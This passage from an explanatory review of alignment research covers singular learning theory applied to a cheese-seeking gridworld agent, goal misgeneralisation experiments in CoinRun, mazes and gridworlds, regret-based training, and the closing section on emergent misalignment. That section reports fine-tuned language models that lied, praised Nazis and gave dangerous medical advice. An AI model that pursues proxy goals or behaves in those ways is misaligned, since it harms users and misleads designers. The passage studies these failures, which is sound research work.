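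When $\alpha = 0$, the gap is zero and the odds in favour of the simpler policy are proportional to $n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$. More of the same data therefore strengthens the preference and never makes the learner switch. If the two values of $\lambda$ differ by 1, ten times as many episodes make the odds ten times as great.

The figure of 202 does not apply when $\alpha = 0$. With the cheese always in the corner, a parameter change that ruins the mouse's response to moved cheese adds no regret, so the ability to respond to it need not increase $\lambda$. Elliott and colleagues estimated the coefficients of their trained mice on corner episodes alone. The estimate often spiked or bent when a mouse changed from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking, even though both policies have zero regret on those episodes. But these estimates varied much more than the others, both within and between runs, so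 they do not establish a reliable difference between the two policies.

### Three policies in the cheese gridworld

In the main experiment, Elliott and colleagues trained 25 mice with REINFORCE, using $\alpha = 0.6$ and a discount factor of 0.98, and varied only the random seed. The mice kept one policy for a long time, then changed quickly to another. In the first phase, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability wherever it is. In the second, it takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible. In the third, it goes straight to the cheese. A program assigned a network to a phase if its action probabilities were close enough to that phase's ideal policy.

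They estimated $\lambda$ at six points in each phase. The table gives the average over the 25 models, with the standard deviation in brackets. The other columns describe the ideal version of each policy and follow from the rules of the grid.

| Policy | Reaches cheese in a random cell | Regret | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 8% of episodes | 0.51 | 28 (6) |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 29% | 0.37 | 126 (47) |
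| To the cheese | 100% | 0 | 329 (85) |

At each transition, regret fell and the estimated coefficient rose, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The size of the weights instead rose steadily throughout training, so the estimated coefficient does not simply measure how large the weights are. Elliott and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that the coefficient is a linear function of regret ($p = 0.0001$).

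All three coefficients are tiny for a network of this size. Its layers contain about 197,000 parameters, so a minimum with no flat directions would have a coefficient of nearly 99,000.

The coefficient also declined slowly during the third phase of every run, while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

They then varied $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.7 and the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 runs for each of the 12 combinations. Every mouse skipped the middle phase, going directly from the first policy to the third, when the discount factor was 0.99 and $\alpha$ was 0.6 or 0.7. Some mice also skipped it when the discount factor was 0.98 and $\alpha$ was 0.7.

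### Checking the numbers against the formula

Elliott and colleagues claim only a qualitative match between the formula and SGD. A stricter comparison using their figures shows a much weaker match.

The regret gap between the second and third policies is 0.37, which gives a ratio of about 540 and a critical sample size $n^*$ of about 4,600 episodes. Each update in the experiment used 9,600 parallel environments, so the Bayesian learner would have switched to cheese-seeking within the first update. In the plotted run, however, the mouse had not switched after 2,000 updates and about 19 million episodes. The mismatch depends partly on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by a constant changes every regret gap, and therefore $n^*$, without changing the best policy.

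A second comparison does not depend on units. As the data grow, the posterior passes through a middle policy only if the first improvement adds less complexity per unit of regret removed than the second does. Going from the first policy to the second adds 98 to $\lambda$ and removes 0.14 of regret, a ratio of about 700. The ratio for going from the second to the third is about 540. The third policy therefore overtakes both others before the second overtakes the first, so a Bayesian learner with these coefficients would skip the middle phase. In the experiment, however, 23 of the 25 mice went through all three phases.

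The formula does correctly predict which changes make training more likely to skip the middle phase. A larger $\alpha$ makes cheese-seeking more valuable relative to corner-seeking. With a discount factor closer to 1, wandering to the corner instead of going straight there loses less return, which reduces the second policy's advantage over the first. Both changes made the middle phase less likely to appear, as predicted.

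The formula does less well on timing. Raising $\alpha$ widens the regret gap between the two policies, because the first-phase policy reaches randomly placed cheese far less often than the second-phase policy. If the coefficients stay the same, the formula implies that the mice should move to the second phase earlier. But when Elliott and colleagues fitted a line to the number of updates before the move, they found that each increase of 0.1 in $\alpha$ delayed it by about 69 updates.

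Errors in the coefficients could explain some of these mismatches. Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a network of this size, so the paper estimates it by sampling. Starting from the trained parameters, the sampler takes thousands of small steps that combine the regret gradient, random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in regret multiplied by a constant, here 1,000. In theory this gives $\lambda$, because if $V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^\lambda$ and the sampler weights each parameter setting by $e^{-1000\varepsilon}$, the average rise in regret $\varepsilon$ is $\lambda/1000$.

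An estimate of 329 therefore means that the sampled policies had 0.33 more regret than the trained one. That is nearly as bad as the corner-seeking policy, so the samples extend beyond the immediate surroundings of the cheese-seeker. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler is probably biased by an unknown amount. The order of the three estimates is still informative, since random changes to the parameters reduce a cheese-seeker's reward much more than that of a mouse that wanders up and left.

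*From Global to Local* (2025) reports that researchers have used similar sampling in other large networks and found that changes in the estimate coincided with qualitative changes in behaviour. This supports using the estimate to detect changes in a network, whether or not its value equals $\lambda$.

### The conditions of the theorem

Elliott and colleagues' main theorem requires that no possible episode earns more than the best average reward achievable from its starting state. Deterministic environments such as the gridworld satisfy this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. The starting state can be random, but randomness after the start usually violates the condition. For example, if pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the best achievable average is 0.5, but a lucky pull earns 1. Elliott and colleagues say that extending the theorem much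 beyond deterministic environments will require new techniques.

The theorem covers a policy with non-zero regret only if the policy is a local minimum of the regret and meets a condition on the variance of the estimates. The authors prove that the variance condition holds at global minima and say that it needs checking elsewhere. The simpler, worse policy is never a global minimum, so the comparison between the two policies depends on a condition that the authors have not verified for the gridworld.

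The first two policies may not be local minima. The mice eventually left both, which would be natural if the plateaus were saddles or very gentle slopes. The sampler's settings were also chosen to limit the time it spent on policies better than the trained one, but at a true local minimum there would be no better policies nearby.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the policy is an analytic function of the parameters, which rules out kinks. But the network in the experiment uses ReLU units, which each have a kink.

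### From the posterior to SGD

Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would describe a Bayesian learner. The posterior can shift its weight to a distant region as soon as that region has lower free energy, whereas SGD has to move a single set of parameters there step by step. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relation between SGD and the Bayesian posterior as an open problem, and Elliott and colleagues still describe it as one.

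*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would approximate Langevin dynamics, which samples from a version of the Bayesian posterior, if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. In practice, batch noise varies with the parameters and the direction. Corlouer and colleagues cite work showing that SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not. In their own model of deep linear networks, the final distribution of each learned strength resembles the one from Langevin dynamics only if the labels are noisy. Without label noise, SGD ends at the same point as gradient descent.

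Some results support a looser connection. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, with the flat directions of the loss determining where the parameters can easily go. For suitable training settings, they derive a local steady state close to a tempered posterior, which gives the data more or less weight than usual. This steady state covers only the regions that SGD can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that Langevin dynamics at small learning rates is pulled along the set of minima towards the more singular ones. Such a pull might explain why the mice's coefficients declined during the third phase without any change in regret.

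The opposing staircases are weaker evidence for the Bayesian account, because ordinary gradient descent can produce them too. The deep linear networks that Corlouer and colleagues studied learn their modes in the same order with or without noise, and each new mode lowers the loss and makes the solution more complex. The parameters reach the simpler solutions first because of where they start and which gradients are strongest, not because of free energy. This might also explain why most of the mice went through a middle phase that a Bayesian learner with the same coefficients would have skipped.

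### Criticisms of the theory

Joar Skalse argues in his 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. His main objection is that $\lambda$ depends on how parameters map to functions and need not match what anyone would call simplicity. He illustrates this with a learning machine whose 15 parameters encode polynomials.

The problem appears even in a model with one parameter, $w$, that outputs $5 + w^3$ for every input. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is $w^6$ and $\lambda$ is 1/6. If the right answer is 0, the squared error rises quadratically around the solution and $\lambda$ is 1/2. By this measure, always answering 5 is simpler than always answering 0, but only because of how the model is written.

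A defender of the theory, replying under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepted much of this. The defender claimed that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, although several problems remain open, including the link to SGD. But the defender conceded that the theory does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Skalse thinks that a low $\lambda$ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks, but argues that the theorems do not establish this. For the mice, this means that researchers would have to measure whether corner-seeking has a lower coefficient, because they cannot infer it from the short description "go to the corner".

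Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked with these estimates, raises a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The formula holds for a fixed network in the limit of infinite data, and he argues that large networks may be far from that limit even if they learn in a Bayesian way. In the worst case, the amount of data required grows exponentially with a power of the number of parameters. He adds that almost any small change to the loss removes exact flatness.

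For example, adding $0.0001w^2$ to the loss $w^4$ raises the exact coefficient $\lambda$ from ¼ to ½. But the new term matters only when $|w|$ is below about 0.01 and the loss is around $10^{-8}$, so a learner with far fewer than 100 million examples would behave as if $\lambda$ were still ¼. For that learner, ¼ is more useful than the theorem's value of ½, which is correct in the limit of infinite data.

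Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the theory fails for Bayesian learning itself. The first is networks that learn addition on a clock face. A different theory correctly predicts their free energy, whose leading term comes from the random variation of many neurons rather than the geometry around one singular point. The second is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory works best when each component of the matrix is either clearly present or exactly absent, but in trained networks the components' strengths tail off gradually.

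Vaintrob considers the estimated coefficient a useful physical measurement, similar to a heat capacity, and objects only to the claim that singularities explain it. If he is right, Elliott and colleagues measured something real about how easily each policy breaks, but their theorem may not explain why training moved between the policies.

### The inference to alignment

Elliott and colleagues draw a broader lesson from the formula. On what they call the standard view, an early policy is a rough version of the later one, and any remaining faults come from poor optimisation or too little computing power. On their view, an early policy may follow a quite different rule, and a learner may stay with it because the better policy is too complex for the available data. They suppose that the best policy is safe, and call any policy misaligned if its regret exceeds the best by more than some allowance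 $\delta G$. A Bayesian learner can then prefer a misaligned policy if its $\lambda$ is lower than that of the safe one by more than

$$\frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G.$$

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a related case for studying how data shape a network's structure and generalisation. It accepts that SGD may not find the parameters the posterior favours most, but treats the theory as a useful guide.

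Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation may be an instance of this preference for simpler policies. The corner-seeking mouse fits their definition, since a designer who wanted a cheese-seeker would be disappointed if training stopped in the second phase. But this mouse fails during training, where its average return is 0.49 out of a possible 0.86, so anyone who compared the two numbers would see that something was wrong. A mouse trained with $\alpha = 0$ is a harder case because the problem doesn't show in its training return. The regret gap is then zero, so under the theory training favours the corner-seeker only if its coefficient on corner episodes is lower, which the measurements do not establish.

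Taken at face value, the formula implies little risk that training will prefer a simpler but worse-scoring policy at any other value of $\alpha$. A full run of 8,138 updates used about 78 million episodes, so $n/\log n$ is about 4.3 million. A difference of 202 in $\lambda$ could then outweigh a regret gap only if the gap was below 0.00005, which corresponds to $\alpha$ below 0.00008. In practice this offers little reassurance, because SGD took thousands of times more episodes to switch to cheese-seeking than the formula predicts. The reassurance also assumes that the reward is right. If the reward has a flaw, more data favours the policy that best exploits the flaw.

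The paper extends the argument to reward models, which may learn to favour longer answers because that rule is simpler than recognising quality. It also suggests that an agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources everywhere, since one habit could be simpler than a separate strategy for each environment. This second proposal is speculative. The paper does not measure $\lambda$ for a resource-seeking policy, and Skalse's objection applies fully, because a habit that is easy to describe may still have a high coefficient in a particular network.

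A designer could apply the formula by changing the data so that the unwanted policy has more regret, which in the gridworld means raising $\alpha$. *Patterning* (2026) offers a more general method for supervised learning, which measures how the posterior responds to small changes in the data and then uses this to choose data that favour a desired internal structure. Elliott and colleagues propose adapting it to reinforcement learning by adjusting the starting states during training, but have not yet tested this.

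## Experiments in which agents learn the wrong goal

Like the corner-seeking mouse, small agents trained on video games and mazes have repeatedly kept their skills in new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal, even though their training reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues produced what they describe as the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning, and defined it in a way that separates it from simple incompetence.

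### Separating a wrong goal from lost competence

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a trained policy shows objective misgeneralisation in a new environment if two conditions hold. Its reward there is low, and, in the comparison described earlier, the agent explanation of its behaviour beats the device explanation on average. The two explanations give a run the probabilities

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

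where $\tau$ is a recorded run, $R$ ranges over possible rewards, $d$ ranges over fixed rules for choosing actions, and $\eta$ is the weight that each reward or rule has before anyone sees the run.

The test of the definition used a 20 by 20 grid and four kinds of scripted run. Each possible reward was for reaching one particular cell, and each device's move depended only on the cell directly ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

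| Run | Agents | Devices | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The run in which the agent goes to the old location earns little reward but looks strongly goal-directed, so it counts as objective misgeneralisation. The run in which the agent wanders also earns little reward, but device models explain its behaviour slightly better than agent models do, so it counts as a loss of competence.

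These runs did not come from a trained network, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In their video-game experiments, they inferred the agent's goal by watching its behavior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low" reward, so people could disagree about whether the term applies to an agent that still reaches its target half the time.

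Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any learning system. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. Its actual behaviour must fit some other goal, though nothing inside the system has to represent that goal. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, but it excludes a case that Langosco and colleagues' definition includes, in which an agent competently heads for the wrong place because it could not have reached the right one.

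Both definitions describe a failure after it has happened. Underspecification makes the failure possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls underspecification about goals "goal-environment ambiguity".

### Coins, mazes and keys

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the far right and a reward of 10 for reaching it. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

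The training levels varied widely, but every one was consistent with both "go right" and "get the coin", so adding more of the same would not have helped. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level, and then found coins placed anywhere in it.

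An agent that ignores the coin will still reach it sometimes, so both teams compared their agents with a case where the coin is invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, even when it had always been at the end during training. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference, so across both studies the coin had at most a modest effect on the agents' behavior.

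Langosco and colleagues' other tasks used different kinds of proxy:

- In one maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When it moved, the agent went to the corner. Placing the cheese anywhere within a small region around the corner made the proxy imperfect, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.
- In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The experimenters then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way.
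- In the third task, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest brought a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

Choosing the yellow gem is less clearly a mistake than the other examples. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person given the same training might also have chosen the gem. The choice becomes an error only once the designer says that the task was to collect lines. In the key task, the proxy was imperfect even during training. Keys were useful there only for opening chests, but the agent seems to have learned to collect them for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent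 came across them more often than it opened chests.

### Failures that appear when the agent succeeds

In Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent's own success can create the unfamiliar situation. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent receives a reward of +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. A shield destroys a monster on contact but earns no reward. One agent was trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps did not do this, and behaved almost exactly like one trained in episodes of 200.

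In this experiment, the training data contained evidence against the proxy. The short-episode agent sometimes received a reward for eating an apple but never for getting a shield. However, a policy that overvalued shields lost little reward in 25 steps, so training did little to correct it. The effect was also partial, since the agent still ate some apples after the monsters were gone.

Another of their agents learned continuously, with no separate test phase, in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long period before learning to leave some standing. This is close to ordinary trial and error, because later rewards corrected the behaviour. But correction was possible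 only because a few trees always grew back. In versions without this guaranteed regrowth, the agent still drove the trees to extinction.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in a hidden order, often alongside a bot that already had the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When it was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that one too, repeatedly incurring penalties. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect the error. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck. Getting stuck or moving at random usually earns a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent did worse by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal than it would have by failing to navigate.

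Only the correct order earned a reward in training, so the reward did not cause the error. Another part of the loss, which trained the network to predict the bot's relative position, might have contributed by making following easier to learn, although it did not reward following.

Shah and colleagues also discuss language-model cases, one of which they consider doubtful. They warn that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

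### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these cases into a general problem. An environment has many possible levels, such as mazes with different layouts. A policy's regret in a level is how far its true return falls short of the best possible there. A level is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy has regret greater than $C$. The gridworld episodes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing. In training, a fraction $\alpha$ of levels are $C$-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the fraction rises to $\beta$. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

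Real training never optimises perfectly, so suppose it returns some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but loses more than $\beta C$ of true return there. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, in the most harmful way the definition allows. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within $\varepsilon$.

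The alternative, *minimax expected regret*, is to judge a policy by its expected regret on the distribution of levels where that regret is highest. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one in deployment, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

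Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the mouse earns 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, ignoring discounting. The third policy in this table finds the moved cheese in half the distinguishing levels.

| Policy | Average return in training | Worst-case regret | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |
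| Finds half of the moved cheese | 0.995 | 1 | 0.55 |

If training stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may produce any of the three policies. If it gets within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret, it can produce only the cheese-seeker, because an adversary could fill the distribution with levels where the other policies fail. Optimising the average more accurately also helps, but slowly, because an average training loss of $\varepsilon$ allows a loss of up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ on the distinguishing levels. Even with a tolerance of 0.004, the mouse could fail in 40% of those levels.

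Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about average return shows that a bad policy is allowed, not that training will find it. Which of the acceptable policies training reaches depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out. (Elliott and colleagues' account of the cheese gridworld in terms of complexity is one attempt to fill that gap.)

The minimax regret guarantee also needs strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce every kind of level found in deployment, and the reward must be correct in all of them. The designer does not need to know what the proxy is, but a designer who could already list and score those levels would have solved much of the problem. If the policy cannot fully observe the level, there may be no single policy that is best on every level, and the guarantee weakens by the lowest worst-case regret that a single policy can achieve.

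The choice of regret instead of return also matters. An adversary that minimises return can choose levels that no agent can solve. Regret in those levels is zero, so a regret-maximising adversary does not favour them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a return-minimising adversary on the cheese maze, for most training mixtures about 80% of the levels it selected were unsolvable, and the agents did not learn to perform well even in ordinary levels.

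### Searching for high-regret levels

No practical method finds the exact worst case, so the experiments used approximations. The baseline, *domain randomisation*, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises average return. *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) draws levels from the same distribution but stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting place. In the main experiments, these edits could create more distinguishing levels from an existing one but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

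The experimenters compared two estimates of regret. The practical estimate takes the highest return the agent has earned in a level and subtracts the agent's current average return. The "oracle" estimate instead uses the true maximum return, which a graph algorithm can compute in these small mazes but would not normally be available.

All three environments were mazes on a 13 by 13 grid. One was the cheese-in-the-corner maze. In another, the cheese was on a dish in ordinary levels and away from it in distinguishing levels. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with none and all as baselines.

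With domain randomisation, agents misgeneralised in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is evidently not a general threshold. The failing agents were still competent, since they did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones.

The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In the corner task, all of them generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was robust in every environment at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, domain randomisation would meet only about 16 such levels in 200 million steps, so being able to copy and vary a rare level is a large advantage.

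The practical methods fell short of the theorem in several ways:

- Every method except ACCEL with the oracle estimate had some positive share of distinguishing levels below which it failed in at least one task. If distinguishing levels are very rare, a method may not meet one to keep.
- With no distinguishing levels at all, ACCEL succeeded only when the experimenters allowed edits that could create them, for example by moving the cheese.
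- In the key task, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never earned more than 1 and now earns 1, the estimated regret is 0 when the true regret is 2. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the method passed over the levels it most needed.
- Maps of performance by cheese position revealed blind spots, where a policy that usually found the cheese did not.

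The regret-based methods took roughly twice as long to run in the two simpler tasks, because they need extra episodes to assess levels. Training longer with domain randomisation was not an adequate substitute. In the dish task, longer training gradually removed the failure when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, but at lower shares domain randomisation was still less robust after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

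The dish task also gives some evidence about inductive bias. The network's input normally repeated the dish's position in six channels and gave the cheese only one. When the experimenters reduced the dish to one channel, every method became fairly robust, including domain randomisation. The reward and the levels had not changed, so the repeated channels must have made the proxy easier to learn.

### Learning several possible rewards

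Regret-based training needs a correct reward in unusual levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to train an agent without one in *CoinRun*. The agent first trained normally, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved and recorded images from the first 50 time steps, without receiving rewards. An algorithm called ACE used these images to construct two candidate rewards that fitted the original training. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other getting the coin.

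A person then looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the candidate whose image showed success. That choice was the only human input about the new levels. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
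| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The agent with the chosen reward sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. The word "solving" in the paper's title is too strong a description of the result on misgeneralisation in CoinRun, because the agent with the chosen reward still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of its gain might also come from extra training in the new levels, which the standard agent did not have.

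A single choice was enough because there were only two candidate rewards and the difference between them was easy to see in a picture. The method also needs images from the new environment before deployment. ACE is proprietary and the paper does not set out its steps, so readers cannot tell from it how the method would handle a task with many plausible goals. Shah and colleagues raise the related concern that a system may be too cautious to be useful if it keeps several hypotheses and asks a person whenever the hypotheses conflict.

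### Predicting the goal from the training history

In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined which goal an agent would learn, not just whether it would learn the wrong one. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on two in sequence. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

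Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the gap between two scores to predict how often the agent would choose one over the other. When they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the object chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

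Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred the object of the right colour. Both teams used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone does not determine which feature an agent prefers. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

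A simple model reproduces all of this. Suppose that an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape, that training always raises the target's value to 5, and that four fifths of any increase goes to shape. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 1 and the cross shape 4, so the agent would prefer a blue cross, worth 4, to a red ring, worth 1. Training it next on red rings adds only 4, because a red ring is already worth 1. Of this increase, 0.8 goes to red and 3.2 to the ring shape. A blue cross is therefore still worth more than a blue ring, 4 compared with 3.2. Under the logistic rule that Brown and Young use to turn values into choices, the agent would choose the blue cross over the blue ring about 69% of the time, even though its most recent training was on rings.

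Brown and Young's actual model estimates how much each feature takes to learn and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. They fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse, so order matters less than the persistence of early goals might suggest.

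The study covers many training histories, but the agents' networks are small, with about 4.8 million parameters, and each agent was trained with a single random seed. The goals are also simple combinations of visible features. Brown and Young present the study as groundwork for studying systems that go through many stages of training.

### Wrong goals and unseen coins

One could object that "goal" is only an observer's description, and that these agents may just fail to perceive the object the designer cares about. The CoinRun results are open to this objection because the coin provided no information during training that the end wall didn't also provide, so learning to recognise coins would have improved the network's performance little. Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible made almost no difference, which is consistent with both an agent that cannot perceive the coin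 and one that perceives it but has no tendency to approach it.

Other cases are harder to explain this way. The agent in the key task opened chests as well as collecting keys, so it responded to both but gave them the wrong priority. The agent in Monster Gridworld ate apples. The case of the sphere-following agent is less clear, because it had usually followed a reliable bot and might never have learned to use the rewards in its input. Even for CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues' agent improved after 100,000 steps of extra training, compared with 200 million originally. This suggests that it could quickly learn to seek the coin, which is roughly what Shah and colleagues mean by being capable of the intended task.

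Whether or not a goal is only a description, some of these descriptions predicted behaviour in new tests. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents might have been heading right or heading for the end wall, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. Agents that reached it went through and continued right in all 114 trials. The scores in Brown and Young's study also predicted choices that had not been used to fit them.

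However, accurate prediction does not show that the network represents the goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree that a person can read directly. The agent trained in a room where the target was always in the top right corner and a patch of lava never moved, and it solved the task consistently. The tree showed that it had only learned to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. An observer who saw only its behavior would naturally have said that it was going to the target. The agent had not learned to go around lava in a new place, so moving the lava would expose a lack of competence as well as a missing goal.

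Ordinary networks are harder to interpret, but Langosco and colleagues examined one internal signal in their CoinRun agents. Each agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, although the researchers caution that such maps are hard to interpret.

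The critic's value estimates did not match the actor's behaviour either. In the permeable-wall test, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept going. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

The right fix depends on whether the fault lies in the agent's perception or in its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans using a learned model of its environment and a separate learned reward. Improving the model would probably reduce the agent's mistakes. But if the learned reward is systematically wrong, the same improvement could make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

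## Language models that learn more than their fine-tuning data asks

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding questions paired with answers that all contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that, in conversations unrelated to code, the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

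Like the corner-seeking mouse, these models generalised in a way that their training data neither required nor ruled out. The data contained no ordinary conversations, so a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before would also have fitted the data. Most people would have expected that outcome, since the models had behaved well in conversation before fine-tuning. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the actual result.

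The insecure code alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues also trained models on data in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and those models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

### A narrow solution and a general one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested most directly why training produces the broad behaviour, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They had GPT-4o write harmless questions on a topic, such as medicine, with a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on this data, and every model they tested became broadly misaligned. To measure this, they collected 400 answers to eight open-ended questions from each model and had another language model judge them.

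A *general* solution gives bad answers on all topics, while a *narrow* one gives them only on the topic of the training data. The team's preliminary 2025 figures compare several attempts to produce the narrow solution from 6,000 examples of bad medical advice.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
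| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other topics | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty on other topics | up to 65% | 0% |

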